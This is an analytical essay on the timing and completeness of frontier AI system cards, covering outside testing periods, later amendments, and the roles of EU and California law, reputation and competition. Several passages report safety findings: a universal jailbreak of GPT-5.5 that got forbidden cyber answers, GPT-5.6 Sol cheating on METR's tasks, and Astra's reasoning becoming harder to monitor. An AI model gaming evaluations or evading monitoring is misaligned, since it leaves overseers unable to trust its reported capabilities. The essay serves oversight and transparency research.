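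Samadi also argues that length "can create its own opacity", and that it matters less than whether an outsider can follow the developer's reasoning from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard and the decision to release. On this view, the amount of detail in Meta's long Muse Spark report could reassure readers before they understand the limits of the comparisons.

Some complaints about short cards are about missing content, which is a better objection than page count. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". thezvi later found the GPT-5.6 preview card a light read that lacked many things an Anthropic card would include.

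Yet a few lines of a short card can be very informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on release day, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The technique got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The card adds that OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but that the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. It also reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks verified in OpenAI's other outside testing campaigns.

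### How long outsiders had to test

Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the periods that are public, mostly from system cards and the testers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Michael Chen (miclchen) spot-checked and corrected it, so the list is more useful for finding the original documents than as evidence. Several entries come from METR, a research group that tests how well AI models carry out long software tasks on their own.

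| Model | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
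| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI's last three entries, of three weeks, two weeks and eight days, cover different kinds of work, so they may not show a steady decline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, confirms that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It used question sets on virology and molecular biology, some computer-based design tasks and about 22 hours of conversation between its experts and the model. Eight days may be enough for that work but too few for METR's software tasks. There is no METR figure for GPT-5.5 to compare with the others, because METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations published between November 2025 and June 2026.

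GPT-5 is also a misleading baseline. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access to that model than usual. METR's testing periods with OpenAI models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The drop could be because METR regarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

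The UK institute's work on Anthropic's models is a fairer comparison, because the tester and the developer stay the same. Three entries are too few to show a trend, but three working days is very little time to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. In this case, a system card published on time did come with little outside testing. However, Anthropic was already publishing on release day in February 2025, when METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, so the short testing periods are not the result of a new habit of publishing on time.

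A release-day deadline can still shorten testing, because the developer needs the testers' results before it finishes the card. METR delivered preliminary findings six days before the launch of GPT-5 and five days before that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5, but its access ended two weeks before the date on the card, so the deadline alone probably doesn't explain the short testing time.

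According to Chen, the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. In the table, only the period for GPT-5 comes close. METR got the model 20 business days before its release but sent its preliminary results after about 17. A shorter period for one outside evaluator doesn't prove a breach of the Code, since the developer's own staff may have tested for much longer.

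Even an accurate count of testing days can overstate how long an evaluator had to produce its main results. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and what OpenAI considered the final version on 7 November. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It collected the main results in its published report after that notice, when much of the nominal two weeks had passed, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

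Better access doesn't guarantee a clear result either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR (2026) see the model's raw reasoning and answered questions about risk. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the two estimates were only 2 hours 42 minutes and 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of its figures for Sol robust. More days of testing with the same tasks would probably not have helped. METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

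### Reusing another model's results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) has only five numbered pages and a cover because it reuses earlier work. For training data, known limitations, acceptable uses and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model on which Google based Flash. Google ran new automated tests of content safety, and specialist teams tried to provoke harmful answers, but Google reported no new tests for dangerous capabilities. It reasoned that Flash was unlikely to reach a critical capability level because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any.

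This reasoning is sound only if the larger model is at least as capable as the smaller one in every area of danger, not just overall. Google recommends Flash for everyday coding and autonomous work, and a model that is good at those things could match a larger one on some cyberattack tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had already met Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, so a few cybersecurity tests of Flash, like those Google later ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, would have been useful. New tests would add less in areas where Pro was far from the critical level.

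A developer also can't infer how a model behaves from an upper limit on what it can do. A weaker model may be easier to trick into breaking its rules, so the developer has to test refusals and similar behaviour again. Google did this for Flash, at least for ordinary harmful content.

Applying a weaker model's results to a stronger one is riskier. Google apparently did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned out to meet an alert threshold. OpenAI takes a similar risk in the GPT-5.5 card, where it generally treats the standard model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model with extra computation running in parallel while it answers, which should make it more capable. The standard model's scores on dangerous tasks would then be closer to a minimum for Pro than a maximum. OpenAI says it tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation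 could materially change the risk, which is reasonable if that judgement is right. It did less for the previous generation, when its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

A better example is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model that OpenAI developed by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI tested it on biology, the area in which it had changed, and left out results for other abilities because it considered them comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI disclosed this and made the model available only to approved scientists and institutions.

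If a developer reports that a model is below a threshold without making clear that the test results come from a different model, readers can't tell that the model itself wasn't tested. Google avoided this in the Flash card by naming Gemini 3 Pro and explaining why it relied on that model's results. But its framework assessment contains no figures by risk area to show that Flash was weaker, so readers have to trust Google on that point.

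### Amendments after release

A system card published on time can still change substantially in its first month. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later. The revision explained which tests OpenAI had built after training the model, removed a chart that could confuse readers, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These changes matter because OpenAI had presented better alignment as one of the launch's main safety findings, and readers in the first week had less information for judging how far to trust that finding.

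On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original tests. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days and could have misled anyone considering the model for medical use. The error was serious, but the correction doesn't count as a late disclosure because OpenAI presumably didn't know about the error at launch.

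Results added after publication are harder to classify. On 3 August 2026, 25 days after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make a model disobey its instructions. If OpenAI already had these results in July, it left them out of the original card, but if it ran the tests later, the card may have been complete when published. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the label "Added August 3" gives only the date the text was added.

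Developers sometimes say in advance that a card is only the first instalment. OpenAI promised in the GPT-5.6 preview card to publish an updated version for general availability, and did so in July. In August, it published another card for updated versions of the model, with its first dedicated tests of behaviour towards users under 18. OpenAI also amended the GPT-5.5 card one day after publishing it, to add its safeguards for API access. Publishing in instalments is sensible when a model changes or reaches new groups of users. It becomes a problem when a later instalment contains something that was due at launch, as the Midas Project argues about OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

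Material added to a document later can also look older than it is. OpenAI added its results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on 22 September, but the page is still headed "Published September 3, 2026". Someone who relied on the heading would date those results 19 days too early.

A later card can replace a result while the original card stays unchanged. On resisting malicious instructions hidden in connected services, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 in its own card but 1.000 in the comparison table of the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI says it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones. The 0.963 score may have been correct in April, but a customer who reads only the GPT-5.5 card might not learn that the model has since improved.

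### The case for a brief document on the day

Users need the basic facts on the first day, so a short document that day may still serve them better than a full one weeks later. OpenAI published a separate safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the full card. The version at the front of the card lists seven points, including the unwelcome finding that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable way to monitor it. Those seven points would be more useful to someone choosing a model that week than a 300-page card a month later.

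The argument depends on the developer including unfavorable findings. Meta's launch posts for Muse Spark, for example, came out on time but left out the model's "high risk" rating. Researchers also need the methods and detailed results to check a release decision, most urgently for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, a reasonable compromise would be to publish a short document with every threshold result on release day and commit to a fixed date for the full report. Google's plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro also separated the model card from the full report, but it included neither a card on release day nor a fixed date for the report.

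## How far law, reputation and competition explain the change

Since August 2025, the largest American developers have published safety documents on release day more often than before. The EU and California laws plausibly caused some of this improvement, but OpenAI began publishing its system cards on time before either law applied, and xAI and Meta published late after both had taken effect. Press criticism and competition also fit some cases but not others. There are too few releases to measure how much each cause contributed.

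### The record in three periods

The table counts 53 releases by five American developers. "Same-day" includes documents that probably came out on launch day, such as the card for Claude Opus 4.6. "Undated" means one of the two dates is too uncertain to calculate the delay.

| Developer | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 late (22 days) | 2 same-day | 3 same-day, 1 late (7 days, disputed), 2 undated |
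| OpenAI | 3 same-day, 1 late (23 days), 1 missing | 3 same-day | 3 same-day, 4 undated |
| Anthropic | 2 same-day | 3 same-day | 4 same-day, 5 undated |
| xAI | 1 late (42 days) | 3 undated | 1 same-day, 2 late (about 7 weeks, and 5 or 6 days), 2 undated |
| Meta | 1 same-day | None counted | 1 same-day, 1 late (5 to 11 days), 3 undated |
| All five | 6 same-day, 3 late, 1 missing | 8 same-day, 3 undated | 12 same-day, 4 late, 16 undated |

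The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which never had a public release. It also leaves out the Chinese developers and Mistral, because few of their safety documents have firm dates. GPT-5.5 appears as same-day because OpenAI published its card on release day, 23 April 2026 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch AI also dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March and the Grok 4.3 beta to 17 April, but it is still unclear when their cards first appeared.

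Six of the ten early releases had a safety document on release day. All eight dated releases from the last five months of 2025 did, and so did 12 of the 16 dated releases since then. With numbers this small, a single document changes a period's share by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The undated releases could change the comparison more. If nine or more of the 16 undated documents from 2026 were late, the 2026 on-time share would be 59 percent or less, below the 60 percent of early 2025. The Midas Project was looking for late documents, so it is unlikely to have missed that many, but it could plausibly have missed a few.

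The apparent decline in 2026 comes mostly from xAI and Meta, which had no dated releases in late 2025. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the on-time counts in the three periods are five of eight, eight of eight and ten of eleven. The early releases listed may also be worse than was typical, because critics drew attention to the launches that went wrong. For example, Google's only entry in the first column is its most criticised launch.

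### Law

Google's dates fit a legal explanation fairly well. In March 2025 it was late, but from August, when the EU duties began to apply, it was on time. Developers also revised their standing policies around the legal dates. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's version of 22 September 2025 came a week before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before the law took effect, and xAI published its updated framework two days before.

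Companies were preparing for the law, but a framework is a general policy, and a company that publishes one may still not have a model's card ready by launch day.

California's duty cannot have caused any improvement before 1 January 2026 unless companies anticipated it. They had little reason to do so before 9 July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned his bill into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document the same day. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card on time 23 days later, but the bill had not yet become law and probably didn't prompt it. The bill is more likely to have prompted the Gemini 3 Pro card, which Google published 50 days after the governor signed it, when a company preparing for January could reasonably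 have changed its launch routine.

Preparing early would also have taken little extra work, because a system or model card can serve as the report California requires. Google only had to publish an existing document earlier.

The EU duty was in force when Google's timing improved, but the report it requires is confidential. The duty could still have affected public cards indirectly. A company that must complete a full risk assessment before it launches in the EU, and write it up for the AI Office, already has most of the material for a public card, so publishing a version on launch day takes little extra effort. The law may have helped Google in this way, but outsiders can't check because they don't know when the AI Office received each report.

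It is also unclear how much companies had to change to follow the EU's Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged during the Paris summit of February 2025 that the Code, then still a draft, largely matched the industry's best practice. If the Forum was right, the Code would have changed little for companies that already followed best practice, but it could still have pushed slower ones to catch up.

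OpenAI's record is harder to attribute to either law. Its last known late card was from February 2025, and the last model it is known to have released without a card came out on 14 April. Starting with o3 on 16 April, every OpenAI card whose timing is known has been on time. That run began more than three months before the EU duties applied and almost as long before SB 53 became a transparency bill.

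#### Do the documents refer to the law?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to its Frontier Compliance Framework, the policy the company wrote for California's SB 53. xAI's Grok 4.20 card follows the state's list of required contents, though it came out late. In both cases the law seems to have influenced what the company wrote, but this is weaker evidence that it influenced when the company published.

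Other cards still follow the developers' voluntary policies. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and Forlini reported that the cards omit the risk tiers in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card, published seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, opens with the same statement of purpose Google used in November, that model cards provide "essential information on Gemini models". But companies often keep standard wording after their reasons change, so the repetition is weak evidence that Google's reasons stayed the same.

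#### Do covered developers behave differently?

American developers publish far more safety results than Chinese ones. The rules apply to Chinese developers less often, but they cannot have caused the gap, because it existed before the first duties began in August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) reports more than ten published evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1. It describes the level of detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate.

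Chinese developers may also face fewer EU duties than their models' abilities suggest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Mistral provides better evidence of the law's influence, because what it has published so far matches what the law requires. It has published separate training-data summaries for models in the same family, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The AI Act requires developers to publish those summaries but not their safety tests, and Mistral apparently didn't publish safety tests for Mistral Large 3.

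The same audit shows that a legal duty to publish doesn't ensure publication. When the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 more as missing, about a third of the total. Some of these may concern older models, to which the powers don't apply until August 2027. Apart from any such cases, many providers had gone a year without publishing a document that the law clearly requires.

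California's law poorly explains the differences among the American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the state's threshold of 10^26, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.3 × 10^25. Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models were under 10^26.

If xAI's later models are as large as Grok 4, xAI is the company most likely to have needed to publish a report under California law, yet it has the worst record. Anthropic has the best record, even though the law often may not have required it to publish one. If the legal duty were the main influence, one would expect the opposite. A company near the threshold might follow the rule for every model as a precaution, which would weaken this comparison but wouldn't explain xAI's record.

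A fine is unlikely to make developers publish sooner. Gallagher compares California's $1 million maximum with Anthropic's revenue, which in spring 2026 was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law may have more effect by giving critics a stronger accusation. Since the start of 2026, they have been able to say that a company with a late card may have broken the law. That is more likely to interest journalists, customers and the Attorney General than the accusation critics could make before, that the company had broken a promise.

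### Reputation and custom

Developers were publishing safety documents before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. California's legislature acknowledged this practice in SB 53, and Anthropic writes that much of its compliance framework is "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

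However, many companies did not follow this custom, even after publicly promising to. Twenty companies had committed at Seoul to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit in February 2025. By that December, METR counted only 12 companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the 20 still had none.

Custom and law have also influenced each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. Lawmakers thus wrote into law much of what companies were already doing. A card published on time in 2026 could be due to the law, to custom,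 or to a custom that the law now keeps in place.

Of the developers, Google is the most likely to have changed its behaviour because of criticism. In April 2025, Fortune reported experts' fears that technology companies were backsliding on their promises, and in August UK lawmakers complained in a letter. In November, Google published Gemini 3 Pro's documents at launch, although no law then in force required a public card. The lawmakers' letter probably didn't influence Google's Deep Think card of 1 August, but the spring criticism could have.

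xAI's response to criticism was less lasting. It probably published the Grok 4 card about five weeks after critics complained, but it was late again with Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. Perhaps a poor reputation for safety costs xAI fewer customers than it would cost Google or Anthropic.

Direct questions don't always produce a document either. In February 2026, the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. If the first answer was right, Google didn't have to publish a new model card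 that week. But Google said it had new evaluations, and the inquiry didn't lead it to publish them before the next launch.

Rankings may also put pressure on developers, but they do little to reward prompt publication. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth despite its late Muse Spark report.

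Axios also reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Reputation may still affect when companies publish safety documents, even though it seems to have done little to keep them to these advertised promises. Pausing development as pledged could make a company lose its position in the market, while publishing a card on the right day mostly takes planning. Anyone can also notice a missing card within minutes of a launch, whereas noticing a weakened threshold takes expertise.

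Concern for reputation may therefore do more to make developers publish on time than to improve what they publish. Google fixed the more visible problem, timing, by releasing its Gemini 3.1 Pro card with the model, but the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized the company for giving readers only a quick summary of the framework tests it had run.

### Competition

Competition gives developers a reason to launch before their documents are ready. Epoch AI measures how long each model stays at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

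These figures somewhat overstate the rivalry between companies. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a company's new model can overtake its own previous one. GPT-5's 61-day lead, for example, ended on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. Scores also shift when Epoch AI updates the index. In its account of the leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but in its list of record-setting models, Fable 5 is ahead.

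The release dates alone still show an acceleration. The gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 was 111 days. The next three gaps were 73, 70 and 42 days, and Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, a new model set Epoch AI's record about every 41 days on average.

When rivals catch up this quickly, delaying a launch is expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI by November. Ball says developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay" reduces the time to earn it back. A company that holds a model for three weeks to finish its card would lose almost half of a seven-week lead.

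Anthropic and Google mostly did not publish their safety documents later relative to launch as their releases accelerated, which suggests that speed was not the main influence. Anthropic published its Opus cards within a day of launch, even as the gaps between Opus releases shortened from 111 to 70 days. Google's cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were on time, although the models were released only 93 days apart. However, any delays caused by the faster pace are most likely to be among the undated documents, many of which belong to the busiest periods. These include the documents for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the spring and for Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon in November.

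xAI fits the argument better. It released Grok 4.5 during a summer in which Musk wanted a new model every month, and its card was late. But xAI had also been late a year earlier, before it adopted that schedule.

Competition can also encourage developers to publish, because business customers may want documentation before they adopt a model. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch providers. A developer without a card might lose such customers to a developer with one. This agrees with Stanford's finding that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more.

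Some intermediaries do look for cards. Ask Sage, a company that offers many developers' models, lists an official document for each model in its *Canonical Provider Documentation*. The list includes the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, so it dates from 19 May 2026 or later. Yet it has "no formal card" for Grok 4.20 and refers readers to the Grok 4.1 card as the closest, although xAI's Grok 4.20 card is dated 7 April. Ask Sage may simply have missed that card, but customers who relied on the list would have read about the wrong model.

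None of this shows that customers' demands led developers to publish documents sooner. Customers' freedom to switch also gives developers a reason to launch first, and there is no known case of a customer rejecting a model because its card was late. Business demand might help explain why Anthropic is more punctual than xAI, but it doesn't explain why Google changed in 2025, since it already had business customers.

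### Government access before release

In June 2026, the US government became more directly involved in release dates. An executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis on the legal website Lawfare. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Fable and the restricted Mythos. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

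Giving officials access to models before release could make public documents more punctual. A developer that gives officials a finished model a month before release has an extra month to write the model card, and it may have to organise its test results for the officials anyway. A 30-day wait would have covered Google's 22-day delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not xAI's probable 42-day delay for Grok 4.

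Once officials have examined a model, the pressure to publish could also fall, because the company may feel less need to justify the release in public and outsiders may ask fewer questions. The EU's confidential Model Reports carry the same risk.

The executive order came too late to explain the changes of 2025, but government testing began before the order. According to the newsletter AI Central, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Those tests were voluntary. The center's full list of models and dates isn't public, so outsiders can't compare when developers published cards for models the center tested and for models it didn't.

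The July 2026 releases show no clear pattern. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 was probably on time, xAI's card for Grok 4.5 was five or six days late, and the delay for GPT-5.6 is unknown. It is also unclear which of these models officials saw in advance under the new framework.

Government limits on a launch can also make a document look punctual, because selected companies may use the model for weeks before the documentation delay starts to count. Ball objected to this kind of restricted launch because he thought nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. If he is right, developers will try to keep the restricted periods short, which would also limit the extra time they have to write the documents.

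### Launching later in Europe

A developer could postpone the EU's deadline by launching in the United States first. If developers had often done this after August 2025, the EU duty would not be a good explanation for why they published cards on time at American launches.

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. GovAI collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

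The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. The model that led Epoch AI's index was delayed in the EU only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European software developers could still use that model through the API from the start.

GovAI examined 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56. This was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. In nine cases, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Figueiredo (2026) summed up the result in her headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

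The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. The test was partial because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI also had to infer companies' reasons from public statements by them and others, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when a product isn't ready.

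Delays to EU releases became rarer over the years, and this trend matters more for the timing of safety documents than the causes of the delays. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU, so they don't appear to have used a later European launch to avoid the deadline. In those months, their Model Reports were generally due when the model was released to the American public. This makes the indirect EU explanation more plausible for Google, whose cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash were both on time.

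Meta's Muse Spark appears to have launched in the EU and the US on the same day, so the EU duties probably applied to it from the start.

xAI is outside GovAI's sample. It may have timed the Grok 4.5 card to a later European launch, but one launch is little evidence of a strategy. GovAI itself thinks that American national security measures may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

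### Google compared with Anthropic

One way to look for an effect is a difference-in-differences comparison between a company that had room to improve and one that didn't. The change at the second company serves as an estimate of how the first would have changed without the cause under study.

| Company | Before August 2025 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | −22 days |
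| Anthropic | 0 days (Claude Opus 4) | 0 days (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0 days |

Google's delay shortened by 22 days, while Anthropic's did not change. If faster competition had delayed every developer's documents by a similar amount, subtracting Anthropic's change from Google's would remove that effect.

The 22-day result does not measure the law's effect, because Anthropic, the comparison company, was subject to the law too. Anthropic also had no room to improve, so its figure would be zero whether the law had a strong effect or none. The 22 days include everything that affected Google differently, such as the press criticism, the lawmakers' letter and Google's decision to stop waiting for general availability.

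The size of the change also depends on which documents are compared. Google took 93 days to publish the full technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro but at most a day to publish the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, so comparing those instead of the model cards gives a change of at least 92 days. Google's figure for early 2025 comes from one unusually bad launch, so some improvement was likely at the next one even if nothing else had changed.

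The result is fragile and changes if Google is compared with xAI instead of Anthropic. Like Google, xAI was late to publish in 2025, faced public criticism and accepted the Code's safety chapter. Its delay fell from 42 days for Grok 4 to probably zero for Grok 4.6, so Google would appear to have improved by 20 days less than xAI. But if Grok 4.20 is the later case, with a delay of perhaps 49 days, xAI's delay grew by a week and Google improved by 29 days relative to xAI.
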